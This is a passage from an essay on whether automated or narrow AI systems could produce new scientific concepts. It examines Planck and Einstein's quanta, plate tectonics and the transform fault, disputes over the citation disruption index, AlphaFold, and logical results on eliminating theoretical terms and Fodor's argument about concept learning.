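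In his derivation of December 1900, Planck combined Boltzmann's counting method with his own resonators and gave the energy elements a fixed size. Whether the derivation also introduced a new concept depends on what he thought those elements were.

### What Planck meant by his elements

In the textbook version, Planck announced in December 1900 that a resonator can only have energies of 0, hν, 2hν and so on. Kuhn disputed this in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978). He claimed that restricted energies played no role in Planck's thinking until after 1906, and that Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest introduced the discontinuity that year. Staley recalls in *Reading Black-Body Theory* that many reviewers were puzzled that Kuhn made such a claim but wrote so little in the book about his own theory of revolutions.

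Kuhn argued partly that restricting a resonator's energy would have contradicted Planck's starting point, because Planck's equation connecting radiation to resonators came from classical electrodynamics, in which that energy varies continuously. Kuhn also pointed out that Boltzmann had sometimes given each molecule an exact number of energy elements and sometimes just placed its energy in an interval, such as 2ε to 3ε. Both methods gave the same count, so Planck could have used the first as shorthand for the second. In his lectures of 1906, Planck did write about resonators whose energies lie within an interval.

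The historian Martin Klein, who had written the standard account, replied that the quanta were present in Planck's theory and that Hendrik Lorentz had pointed them out in 1903. Klein saw the 1906 lectures as a retreat from Planck's earlier position. Galison, in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*, thinks that Klein and Kuhn disagreed less than it seemed, since both believed that Planck had not fully understood the methods he took from Boltzmann. In Galison's view, Planck was hardly concerned in 1900 with whether energy is continuous, and historians should not expect someone in the middle of such a change to have complete and consistent beliefs.

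In the volume by Büttner and colleagues, Olivier Darrigol identifies a serious flaw in Kuhn's argument. If Planck had followed Boltzmann as closely as Kuhn claimed, the size of the elements would have dropped out of the calculation and Planck would have arrived at the classical formula. Darrigol builds on work by Allan Needell and argues that Planck was using Boltzmann's probability for a different purpose, to measure disorder inside resonators whose internal workings he had deliberately left unspecified.

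Darrigol nevertheless agrees with Kuhn that Planck did not restrict the energies. His best evidence is a rarely quoted sentence in which Planck, just after introducing the elements, wrote that if dividing the total energy by ε does not give a whole number, one can use a nearby whole number for P. It is hard to see why Planck would have allowed this if he thought resonators could hold only whole elements. His later statements also support this reading. In his Nobel lecture of 1920 he credited Einstein with the first breakthrough in applying the new constant, and near the end of his life he wrote that the constant had been a more radical break than he first suspected.

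### How the formula became a contradiction

Einstein made the break with classical physics clear by connecting Planck's formula to other parts of physics. In 1905 he considered a container holding radiation, resonators and a gas, all at the same temperature. The theory of gases gives the average energy of the molecules, and because the resonators exchange energy with them, each resonator must have an average energy of kT at every frequency. Substituting this value into Planck's own equation for the radiation gives the classical formula, now known as the Rayleigh–Jeans law. That law disagrees with the measurements and implies infinite total energy, because the radiation keeps increasing with frequency.

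In 1906 Einstein concluded that Planck's law requires resonator energies to be whole multiples of hν, and Ehrenfest also found that the law departs from classical physics. Restricted energies were a new concept, which the two men reached by working out what existing theories implied, without new radiation data. The concept changed which energies a resonator could have, but a resonator was still an oscillator. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light itself can behave like a collection of separate quanta was closer to ontology change, because physicists had classed light as a wave.

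Both ideas took years to develop and spread. Einstein's letters show that in 1901 he was wondering whether Planck's resonators could explain how solids store heat, but he was not yet committed to the idea. He published a quantum theory of heat in solids in 1907. Planck accepted the discontinuity around 1908, and the first Solvay conference, in 1911, was the first international meeting at which physicists widely acknowledged that the foundations of classical physics needed at least partial revision. Kuhn's general theory puts the crisis before the new framework, but Büttner and colleagues conclude that in this case it came afterwards, because physicists could not tell whether Planck's law broke with classical physics until someone had tried to connect it with the rest of physics.

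This sequence partly supports both sides. A system built only to fit radiation curves could have found the October formula, but its task would have ended there, because the formula already fitted. Djajadikerta's distinction holds at that point. But good prediction also helped produce the concept, since physicists needed an accurate formula before they could see exactly how it conflicted with classical theory. Einstein then did much of his work by deriving consequences from theories that others had already written down. He needed to know several branches of physics, which is more than a curve-fitting program has but far less than general intelligence.

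### From moving continents to a moving sea floor

Long before plate tectonics, people had proposed that continents move. The cartographer Abraham Ortelius noted in 1596 that the coasts of South America and Africa match, according to *On the origin of continents* in Works in Progress. *A Brief History of Geology* (O'Hara, 2018) dates serious proposals of large continental movements to a 1910 paper by Frank Taylor and a 1915 book by Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who had first presented his theory in 1912.

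Wegener argued that continents move, citing matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on opposite sides of oceans. *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2013) describes his continents as ploughing through the ocean floor like ships, with mountains rising at their bows and island arcs trailing behind. Critics objected that the ocean floor was far too strong for this. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* describes the reception as contemptuous, except among some scientists, mostly from the Southern Hemisphere. The idea that continents move therefore existed for about fifty years before most geologists accepted it.

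New instruments changed the debate by showing geologists the sea floor. By 1952, according to Crow's *Faultlines in geology*, six years of expeditions had produced enough depth soundings for Marie Tharp, at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, to map the middle of the Atlantic. She found a valley running along the crest of a huge undersea mountain range. In 1962 the Princeton geologist Harry Hess proposed that hot rock rises at such ridges, hardens into new sea floor and moves away on both sides, while old sea floor sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. The continents would be carried along instead of ploughing through anything, so the main physical objection to Wegener no longer applied.

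Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews turned Hess's idea into a testable prediction in 1963. Ships towing magnetometers had found alternating stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the sea floor. Evidence was also growing that the Earth's magnetic field had reversed many times, and geologists knew that rock records the field's direction as it cools. Vine and Matthews reasoned that if the sea floor spreads from a ridge, it should carry a record of the reversals in stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on both sides. The stripes would also show how fast the floor moves. If rock 35 km from the ridge formed 700,000 years ago, it has moved 5 cm a year.

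By 1966 surveys had found the symmetrical pattern. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had independently reached the same idea as Vine and Matthews, but journals had rejected his paper. The prediction combined known facts with Hess's proposal. *Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution* attributes the theory's rapid rise in the late 1960s to predictive successes of this kind.

### The transform fault

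The clearest example of a new concept in this history is the transform fault, which the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson introduced in 1965. Long fractures cut across ocean ridges, and at each one the ridge stops and continues some distance to the side. Geologists had interpreted these fractures as a familiar kind of fault, whose two sides slide past each other horizontally. They assumed the ridge had once been continuous and that slip along the fault had pulled the two pieces apart.

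Wilson proposed that the pieces need never have lined up, and that the slip comes from sea floor spreading away from each of them. His interpretation predicts movement in the opposite direction. Suppose that a ridge runs north to south and an east–west fault cuts it, with the northern piece of the ridge 100 km further east than the southern piece. On the older interpretation, the ground north of the fault has moved east relative to the ground south of it. On Wilson's interpretation, the movement depends on the position along the fault:

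| Position along the fault | Sea floor north of the fault | Sea floor south of the fault | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| West of both pieces of ridge | Moves west | Moves west | None |
| Between the two pieces | Moves west | Moves east | North side moves west relative to south side |
| East of both pieces | Moves east | Moves east | None |

Between the two pieces of ridge, the sea floor north of the fault is west of its ridge and spreads west, while the floor south of the fault is east of its ridge and spreads east. If each side moves at 2 cm a year, they slip past each other at 4 cm a year, but the pieces of ridge can stay 100 km apart. Wilson's interpretation also implies that earthquakes should occur almost entirely between the pieces.

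Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Lamont, tested the direction of slip in 1967. The first wave from an earthquake pushes the ground away from the source at some recording stations and pulls it towards the source at others, and the pattern shows which way the fault moved. Earlier records had often been too inconsistent for this method, but in the early 1960s the United States had set up a worldwide network of standard seismographs, largely to help detect nuclear tests. Sykes analysed ten earthquakes on fractures that cross ocean ridges. In all ten, the fault slipped in the direction Wilson had predicted.

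Sykes could state this result in the old vocabulary because seismologists already described faults by the direction of slip, but they lacked a type of fault for which that direction made sense. A program trained in 1960 to sort faults into the established types would have classed these as ordinary faults with horizontal slip. It could have reported the slip correctly, but geologists who relied on its label would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the ridge's past. This supports premise 3 for systems with a fixed list of labels. It is less clear that it supports premise 2's claim about success, because defenders of the older interpretation could also accept the test that settled the question in Wilson's favour.

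### Plates and the concepts that changed

Wilson also described the Earth's ridges, faults and young mountain belts as a connected network that divides the surface into several large, rigid plates. Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in 1967 and Jason Morgan in 1968 worked out the geometry of their motion. They used an eighteenth-century theorem of Leonhard Euler, which implies that any movement of a rigid plate over a sphere is a rotation about an axis through the centre. The relative speed of two plates is therefore

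v = ωR sin θ

where ω is the rate of rotation, R is the Earth's radius and θ is the angle between the point in question and the axis. At 0.6 degrees per million years, the plates move past each other at about 6.7 cm a year where θ is 90 degrees and at half that speed where it is 30 degrees. A single rotation thus predicts the speed and direction of movement along a whole boundary. The mathematics was old, but it applied only once geologists had the concept of a rigid plate.

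Thagard and Greg Nowak modelled the debate over continental drift with ECHO, a program that accepts or rejects competing claims according to how well they fit together with the evidence. But people had to write the claims first, so ECHO could evaluate a theory of moving continents but not come up with one.

Plate tectonics added new concepts, such as "plate" and "transform fault". Adding a concept is the sixth of Thagard's nine original degrees of conceptual change and grade 5 in Bozdag and De Benedetto's shortened list. The theory also regrouped parts of the Earth. South America and the western half of the South Atlantic floor became parts of one plate, whose eastern edge runs down the middle of the ocean instead of along the coast. But geologists still distinguish continental from oceanic crust, and the new division did not require them to reclassify rocks or fossils, so the change seems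 milder than those made by Copernicus and Darwin.

Scholars disagree about whether plate tectonics was a revolution. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, some of the scientists involved called it one and cited Kuhn. In *The Continental Drift Controversy*, Frankel describes a sixty-year debate whose outcome transformed earth science, but in an earlier essay he argues that the revolution did not follow Kuhn's model. Caamaño-Alegre (2016) argues that plate tectonics includes the models of continental drift, and that the successful applications of drift therefore also count as successes of plate tectonics. This is plausible for Wegener's account of where the continents had been, but plate tectonics did not keep his idea that continents ploughed through the sea floor.

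Plate tectonics broke more sharply with the belief that continents don't move. Murray calls the two sides fixism and mobilism and treats them as rival conceptual systems. But a fixist could understand the claim that Africa and South America had once been joined, and reject it, while meaning the same thing by "continent" as a mobilist did. Much of the revolution was therefore a change of belief, like the abandonment of Vulcan but far larger. The transform fault is a better example for premise 2 than the moving continent, because Wilson had to add a new type of fault to the classification before anyone could state his prediction about it.

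## How much of science depends on new concepts

Premise 4 is that the benefits people hope for from automated science depend on discoveries that change concepts. It is easy to confuse with the claims that such discoveries are common and that ordinary research depends on earlier ones. Wolf's essay makes the claim about frequency alongside the claim about benefit, but how often these discoveries happen doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from them. Ordinary research almost certainly does depend on earlier ones, since every chemist uses Lavoisier's idea of an element. But a narrow system can use that idea too, without having to invent it.

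### How often scientists abandon a discovery

Krauss (2024), in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, tested Kuhn's picture of science on more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes. He found that scientists had later abandoned only 1 per cent of them. They had not completely abandoned any major field, such as chemistry, or any major method used across fields, such as statistics or X-ray methods. He concluded that science is mainly cumulative.

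However, scientists can change their concepts without abandoning a discovery. Chemistry continued after Lavoisier and astronomy after Copernicus, so a count of abandoned fields would miss both revolutions. Oxygen would not count as an abandoned discovery either, because chemists kept it and gave up phlogiston. The figure is probably also lower because lists of great discoveries rarely include failed theories. Krauss's result is good evidence that revolutions don't regularly wipe out earlier science, but it doesn't show how many of the 750 discoveries introduced new kinds.

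Other work supports the view that revolutions are rare. In *Revolutionary Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) compared several transformative discoveries and found no common structure. Some began with puzzle solving and others with luck or with several observations coming together. The two also found it hard to clearly distinguish normal from revolutionary science, which makes any count uncertain, including Wolf's. *Science of science* adds that Kuhn took his cases largely from physics up to the early twentieth century, so his pattern may be less typical of biology or medicine, where people expect many of the benefits.

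### What citations can show

Other researchers have tried to measure change in science through citations. The usual measure is the disruption index, or CD index. It looks at papers published after a given paper, often within five years:

CD = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 4, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 4), or about 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score means later authors mostly cited the paper without citing the work it built on.

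Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, applied the index to 40.9 million research articles published between 1965 and 2020. The share scoring above zero fell from 50 to 20 per cent, while the share of "atypical" papers, whose reference lists pair journals that are rarely cited together, rose from 35 to 55 per cent. They interpret this as a shift from replacing ideas to combining them, and link it to the growth of large teams and of practical problem solving, such as the search for drugs.

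The number of disruptive papers can rise even as their share falls. If the number of papers published each year grows more than two and a half times, more papers will score above zero even if their share drops from 50 to 20 per cent. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list a later study of 41 million papers from the same period that found a similar fall in the share but a stable number of highly disruptive papers.

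Li and colleagues also explain why the index is a poor guide to concepts. They found that a high-scoring paper usually covers the same topic as its most influential reference and replaces it, so they propose renaming the measure the displacement index. One of their examples is Watson and Crick's double helix, which displaced a triple helix proposed by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. The two models were rival answers to the same question about DNA's structure, and chemists could describe both in largely the same vocabulary.

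A paper can also score highly because it describes a useful method. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, give the example of a 1951 paper on measuring protein, which other papers have cited more than 355,000 times. A revolutionary paper can also score low, because scientists may keep citing the theory it replaced to compare the two. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether Nobel-winning papers score unusually high. Bornmann and colleagues therefore plan to ask immunologists to name revolutionary papers in their field and rate them on features such as whether they brought in incompatible concepts. They will then compare the answers with the papers' scores. They have addresses for about 18,000 researchers but expect only about 500 (2.8 per cent) to reply.

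### The dispute over the decline

The best-known claim of a decline came in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes this result to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are both zero, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers that scored 1 from one of the original graphs, although they remained in the analysis. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references in the original document. When they removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared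 for papers and shrank for patents. On this account, the measured decline mostly reflects improvements in the databases.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the data used by their critics, Holst and colleagues, were at fault. The critics had relied partly on a free database, and Park and colleagues found that the critics' sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters and similar items, as well as children's books such as *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back* and the Captain Underpants series. Such works don't normally cite anything. After excluding every entry without references from the critics' data, Park and colleagues still found that the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their own data, the disruptiveness score fell by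 0.082.

The two sides' results are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. A fall of 0.082 is small on a scale from −1 to 1 and can look almost flat on a graph, but most papers have such similar scores that the same difference is enough to lift a middle-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. Nature published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. In their published title, as given by their university in Brussels (VUB, 2026), the critics claim only that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline.

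*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) describes another problem, caused by longer reference lists. The more works a paper cites, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them too. Suppose the paper in the example above had a longer reference list, so that three of the six papers in N_F moved to N_B and another eight joined N_R. Its score would drop from 0.33 to (3 − 5)/20, or −0.1, even if its ideas were the same.

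Wu and colleagues list 105 studies of the trend, and most report a decline. Some use no citations, such as one that compares the wording of American patents. Bad records are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, though Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, and many of the studies draw on the same few databases. The outcome matters less for premise 4 than the amount of argument might suggest, because even an accurate index would count papers that replace other papers without measuring how much anyone gained from them.

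### Instruments and revolutions

A different challenge to premise 4 is that new tools cause more scientific revolutions than new concepts do. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the previous five hundred years and seven driven by concepts, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and quantum mechanics. He thought a new concept explains old things in a new way, whereas scientists use new tools to find new things that need explaining. His examples of tools included the telescope and X-ray diffraction, which biologists used to work out the structure of DNA.

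Dyson's count depends on his own judgement of what drove each revolution, and many cases involve both new tools and new concepts. Magnetometers and seismographs were essential to plate tectonics, but geologists also needed the concept of a transform fault to make sense of what the seismographs recorded. In *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors, the historian Peter Galison made the more moderate claim that theory, experiment and instrument-making each have their own traditions, and that one often changes sharply while the others continue unchanged. This fits Krauss's finding that methods survive changes of theory.

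There is some systematic evidence that tools are important. *Predictable serendipity* reports that scientists described a moment of luck in about one in six major discoveries. These discoveries tended to come soon after a new tool was invented, and other researchers with the same tool were able to make them too. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) found that only 6 per cent of major discoveries since 1900 involved no observation. Most discoveries therefore needed data, though collecting it wasn't necessarily the hard part.

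If Dyson is right, premise 4 overstates how much a machine would gain from the ability to invent concepts. A system with that ability but no new measurements might have had little to work with in 1950s geology. A narrow system that improved a microscope or a detector could start a scientific revolution without forming the concept that completed it.

### Where the benefits come from

Djajadikerta gives the best example of practical benefits that did depend on a new concept. In the 1840s the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were more common at low elevations, and he thought poisonous air collected there. The pattern was real, but it arose because low-lying districts were closer to the polluted Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have come up with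 the idea of a microorganism in the water. Germ theory later led to antiseptic surgery and antibiotics, which better predictions of cholera deaths would not have produced.

But some of the benefit was available before germ theory. In the 1850s another London physician, John Snow, compared households that bought water from two different companies. He found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the company that drew its water from a dirty part of the Thames, and 37 among customers of the other. Snow suspected that something in the water multiplied in the body, but the comparison required only a list of each company's customers. Farr's tables lacked a variable that people already had a name for, so city officials could have acted on Snow's figures while still believing that bad air caused cholera.

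AlphaFold is a clear modern case of a large benefit without a new basic concept. Its developers trained it to answer an existing question, what shape a protein takes, much more accurately, and they didn't need a new kind of molecule or a new principle for classifying proteins to do so. National Geographic's *The biggest scientific breakthroughs of the last 25 years* credits the program with speeding up research into possible drugs, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug, but faster research is the kind of progress that people hope for from automated science.

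The science writer Philip Ball points out that the AlphaFold paper would get a low disruption score, which he sees as a reason to doubt the index. This is a fair objection to using the index to measure importance, but a measure of conceptual change should give AlphaFold a low score, because a discovery can be very important without changing any concepts.

AlphaFold nevertheless relies heavily on concepts people had already formed. Chemists had to establish that a protein is a chain of amino acids in a definite order. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein could refold on its own, which suggested that the order of the amino acids determines the protein's shape. AlphaFold's input also includes similar chains from other species, which are informative because the species share ancestors. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only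 alongside a matching mutation in the other, so the two positions tend to vary together. AlphaFold therefore uses Darwin's idea of common descent, one of the most radical changes on Thagard's list.

GPS has a similar history. Li and colleagues use it as an example of recombination, since it joined satellites to radio navigation. Its engineers also had to allow for relativity, because clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, and light travels more than 11 km in that time. GPS could not work properly without Einstein's concepts, but its builders did not have to invent any of comparable depth.

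These cases rule out the strongest version of premise 4, that every major benefit needs a new change of concepts, but not the weaker claim that most of the benefit does. The weaker claim seems hard to test, because testing it requires dividing the credit between an old concept and its later uses. Someone who gives Darwin a share of the credit for AlphaFold will find that changes of concepts produce much of the benefit. But to predict what a narrow system can achieve now, we need to know how much is left to gain from existing concepts.

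The share of science that depends on new concepts probably varies by field. Djajadikerta also describes GNoME, a DeepMind system that in 2023 proposed 2.2 million new materials. It produced most of them by swapping one element for another within a known type of crystal structure. This kind of search could be very valuable if the best materials belong to known types, but even a much longer list might not help if they belong to a type that nobody has described.

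### Conceptual change in ordinary research

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that new concepts also arise outside scientific revolutions. Battleday and Gershman hold that even graduate students regularly make modest conceptual breakthroughs, and that the AI systems of 2024 could not make them.

They base this on how scientists set up a problem. Before searching for a theory, a scientist has to decide which phenomena it should explain and what constraints it must satisfy. Scientists rarely make these decisions just once. A contradiction may lead them to change the constraints, or a theory may turn out to cover more than they expected. Lavoisier, for example, decided that chemistry should also explain changes in the volume of air. When his later measurements didn't agree, he concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities, and he then needed new equipment to tell them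 apart.

This is a convincing description of Lavoisier, but it doesn't show how often graduate students do anything similar. Battleday and Gershman take all their case studies from famous discoveries and don't count conceptual changes in ordinary work. Students can also revise a question without changing its terms, for example by dropping a misleading variable.

If students do often introduce useful new terms, premise 4 becomes much more plausible. But then, as already noted, a single narrow program could refute premise 3 by introducing a useful term.

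### The risk of entrenching existing frameworks

In recent essays, some writers accept that AI will bring large benefits within existing frameworks but worry that new frameworks will later become rarer. Djajadikerta calls the danger "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question. He expects automated research systems to make this worse, because they have to judge their own ideas and the easiest test is agreement with accepted science. A new framework would probably fail that test. *The Industrialization of Research* similarly warns that incremental results will multiply while paradigm shifts become rarer.

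Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, expresses the underlying worry mathematically. He gives each scientific framework f a cost C(f), which rises with the phenomena it can't explain, the difficulty of calculating with it and the obscurity of its concepts. Science then improves by small steps:

f_(t+1) = f_t − η∇C(f_t)

Here ∇C(f_t) is the direction in which the cost rises fastest from the current framework, so the minus sign takes science downhill, and η sets the size of the step. This process can stop in a valley even when there is a deeper one elsewhere. Mabrok argues that training, notation and funding help keep scientists in the valley they already occupy.

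The equation is only an analogy, because nobody can calculate the cost of a framework or show that a much better one exists. One of Mabrok's examples also suggests that scientists are less trapped than he fears. He argues that the standard equations of fluid flow may be part of why turbulence is so hard to understand, and he points to alternatives that simulate discrete particles on a grid. But researchers already use these alternatives.

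There is some evidence that AI is narrowing research. Djajadikerta cites a study by Hao and colleagues, separate from that of Li and colleagues, which analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together they covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, apparently because AI works best where data are plentiful, and that is mostly on established questions. The finding reflects how scientists chose to use AI and doesn't show that AI couldn't help with less familiar topics. Changes in funding or better data on neglected questions might produce a different result.

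Disruption scores don't show a consistent narrowing effect either. Among the studies Wu and colleagues list, one found that economics papers related to machine learning became more disruptive after 2010, and another found that AI research itself became more disruptive after 2014. A third found that disruption declined across nearly all types of AI patent over the past two decades.

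## Whether a new concept can be stated in the old vocabulary

Premise 3 says that a system with fixed outputs and a fixed objective cannot produce new concepts. Its appeal is partly logical, since a system that can use only the terms it starts with may seem unable to express a really new concept. This is true of the image classifier, which cannot combine its labels. But most formal languages let their terms combine, which makes it much less obvious what a fixed vocabulary rules out. Kuhn and Davidson argued over whether people can translate between old and new vocabularies. Logicians have asked the narrower question of whether the old terms can define or replace the new ones.

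### Definitions and partial definitions

An explicit definition gives a condition, in old terms, that holds exactly when the new term applies. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, starts with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. But some kinds of wood sink, and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule uses specific gravity, which Hempel defines as weight divided by volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A hollow iron ball that weighs 400 grams and takes up 500 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.8, and water's is 1, so the ball floats. Replacing "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" leaves every prediction unchanged.

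For this purpose, a definition only has to pick out the same things as the word it defines, given what science accepts as true. It need not capture what people mean by the word. Physicists can define the chemical elements by the particles that compose them, but they needed experiments to find this out. So a term that nobody can define today may become definable later.

Many scientific terms are hard to define explicitly. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues wanted to say when a rat expects food at a certain place. They took a hungry rat that had learned a path to the food, blocked that path, left others open, and watched whether the rat took the one that pointed straight at the place. If we define "expects food there" as "if the rat is in this test, it takes that path", we run into a problem. In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so every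 untested rat would count as expecting food there.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap avoided this by settling for a partial definition: if a rat is in the test, then it expects food there if and only if it takes that path. This doesn't settle whether untested rats expect food, but psychologists can add other tests later. A second test extends the word's meaning, but it also implies that any rat given both tests will pass both or fail both, which could turn out to be false.

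Physics has terms that depend even more heavily on theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), every method of measuring force relies on some law of mechanics, such as Newton's second law or the law for springs. Physicists therefore can't settle what "force" applies to before testing the laws. Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) nevertheless claims that a general method can define such terms. Roughly, force is whatever quantity has the relations to mass and motion that the theory describes. The method works best if exactly one quantity does. Hempel, who was more cautious, found no conclusive argument that all theoretical terms can be defined, or that some cannot, and doubted that any argument would settle the matter for good.

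### Removing the new terms

Even without definitions, logic offers ways to do without new terms. Consider a theory, simplified from one of Hempel's examples, that consists of two statements:

- Anything that smells of garlic and burns the skin is white phosphorus.
- White phosphorus catches fire in air above 30 °C.

Suppose "white phosphorus" is the only new term. The two statements imply that anything that smells of garlic and burns the skin catches fire in air above 30 °C. This sentence uses only old terms, yet it alone implies every prediction in old terms that the theory does.

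In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that something similar is possible for almost any theory. His theorem requires a mechanical procedure for recognising the theory's axioms and checking its proofs, and a way of telling old terms from new ones. Another mechanical procedure then produces a replacement theory that uses only the old terms and has exactly the same consequences in those terms as the original.

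The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described another method in 1929. He replaced each new term with a variable and claimed only that something fits it. The Ramsey sentence of the small theory is: "There is a property such that anything that smells of garlic and burns the skin has it, and anything that has it catches fire in air above 30 °C." In general, if a theory T contains old terms o and new terms t, the change is from

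T(o, t) to ∃X T(o, X)

where ∃X means "there are some X such that". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Ramsey sentence also has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original theory. But it removes less than Craig's method does. Hempel pointed out that it still commits scientists to the existence of the hidden property and takes away only the name.

These results weaken premise 3. A system restricted to old terms could state every prediction that a revolutionary theory makes in those terms. But Craig's procedure needs the finished theory as its input, so someone must invent the new terms before anyone can remove them. The procedure also assumes that the old terms keep their meaning, which is reasonable for a planet's position in the sky but not for the word "planet", which Copernicus's followers applied to a different set of bodies.

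### Why scientists keep terms they could remove

Hempel turned the puzzle into what he called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory's new terms connect observations with each other, laws that connect the observations directly could replace them. If they don't, they are useless. Either way, science doesn't need them. Hempel rejected this conclusion because he thought theories have purposes other than letting scientists deduce one observation from another.

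One drawback of Craig's method for restating a theory in the old vocabulary is that nobody could work with the result. The method always yields infinitely many axioms, even where a few would do, because it includes every old-vocabulary consequence of the original theory as an axiom in at least one form.

Theories also support conclusions that are only probable. In Hempel's own version of the phosphorus example, white phosphorus ignites at 30 °C. It also smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin, but other things may share any of these five features. No observable prediction can be deduced from this theory, so Craig's replacement contains only logical truths. The Ramsey sentence is also trivially true, because a property that nothing has would satisfy it. Yet a chemist who found a lump with all five features would conclude that it was probably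 white phosphorus and would keep it below 30 °C.

*Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument that Craig's replacement loses inductive power, but holds that the replacement can lose explanatory power on any of ten accounts of explanation. The chemist's theory gave her a reason to expect that lumps with these five features would usually catch fire, before she had seen any such lump burn. One could add to the replacement theory a rule that such lumps usually catch fire, stated in old terms, but it is hard to see what reason that theory would give her to expect this beforehand.

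Hempel's last reason is that a new term can guide future research. Scientists who introduce a term such as "magnetic field" treat the known symptoms as signs of something that may have other symptoms, so they look for those too. A list of links between known observations gives them less idea of where to look.

### Fodor's argument about learning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about minds. He held that people think in an inner language, the language of thought, and that nobody can learn a concept that this language cannot already express. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace the argument through three of his works. In the 1975 version it runs roughly as follows:

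1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if her language of thought can express it.
3. The correct hypothesis must include an expression with the same content as the concept.
4. Therefore her language of thought could express the concept before she learned it.

In a typical experiment, a psychologist shows people objects and tells them which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. A learner who already has the concepts "small", "red" and "or" can form this hypothesis, and each example changes how probable she thinks it is. But the examples cannot add a hypothesis that she was unable to form. Rule and Piantadosi note that this also applies to neural networks, because training selects among settings that the network's design already allows.

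In 1981 Fodor added that almost no everyday concept has a definition in simpler terms, so learners could not assemble such concepts from parts. He concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by single words, including "carburettor", are innate, though he admitted that he was not convinced himself. In 2008 he argued that people cannot learn even "green or triangular", because they would already need that concept to state the hypothesis they were testing. He allowed that they might acquire concepts without learning them, for example through a purely physical change in the brain.

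Fodor's argument supports premise 3 less than it might seem to, because it applies to Einstein as much as to a program. Physicists who had never thought of restricted energies came to use the concept. If Fodor was right, they either had the means to express it all along or acquired it without learning it. In the first case, a fixed language did not prevent the kind of conceptual change that matters to science. In the second, a defender of the premise could say that brains undergo some process that machines cannot, but Fodor said very little about how that process would work.

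### Bootstrapping and universal languages

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's conclusion and offers how children learn numbers as a counterexample. Young children memorise the counting words as a list, without knowing what most of them mean. They can also represent small sets of objects. They gradually match the first few words to sets of the right size, and eventually notice that the next word on the list goes with a set that has one more object. When they extend this to the rest of the list, they gain number concepts, such as seven, that neither the list nor the small sets gave them. Carey calls the process bootstrapping.

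The philosopher Georges Rey replied that the children must have been able to express these concepts already, or they could not have formed the generalisation. On his view, bootstrapping lets them use more concepts but doesn't increase what their inner language could express. Carey answered that if this counts as having a concept, everyone has at birth every concept they could ever develop, which nobody would deny. She seems right that this is an odd use of "have". But her account doesn't specify which analogies children can draw, and Rule and Piantadosi think that whether it yields new concepts depends on that.

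Their own reply accepts much of what Fodor said about expressive power. They argue that people cannot gain any more of it because there is none left to gain. Some very simple systems can express every possible computation, and one of these, combinatory logic, needs only two operations:

K x y → x

S x y z → (x z)(y z)

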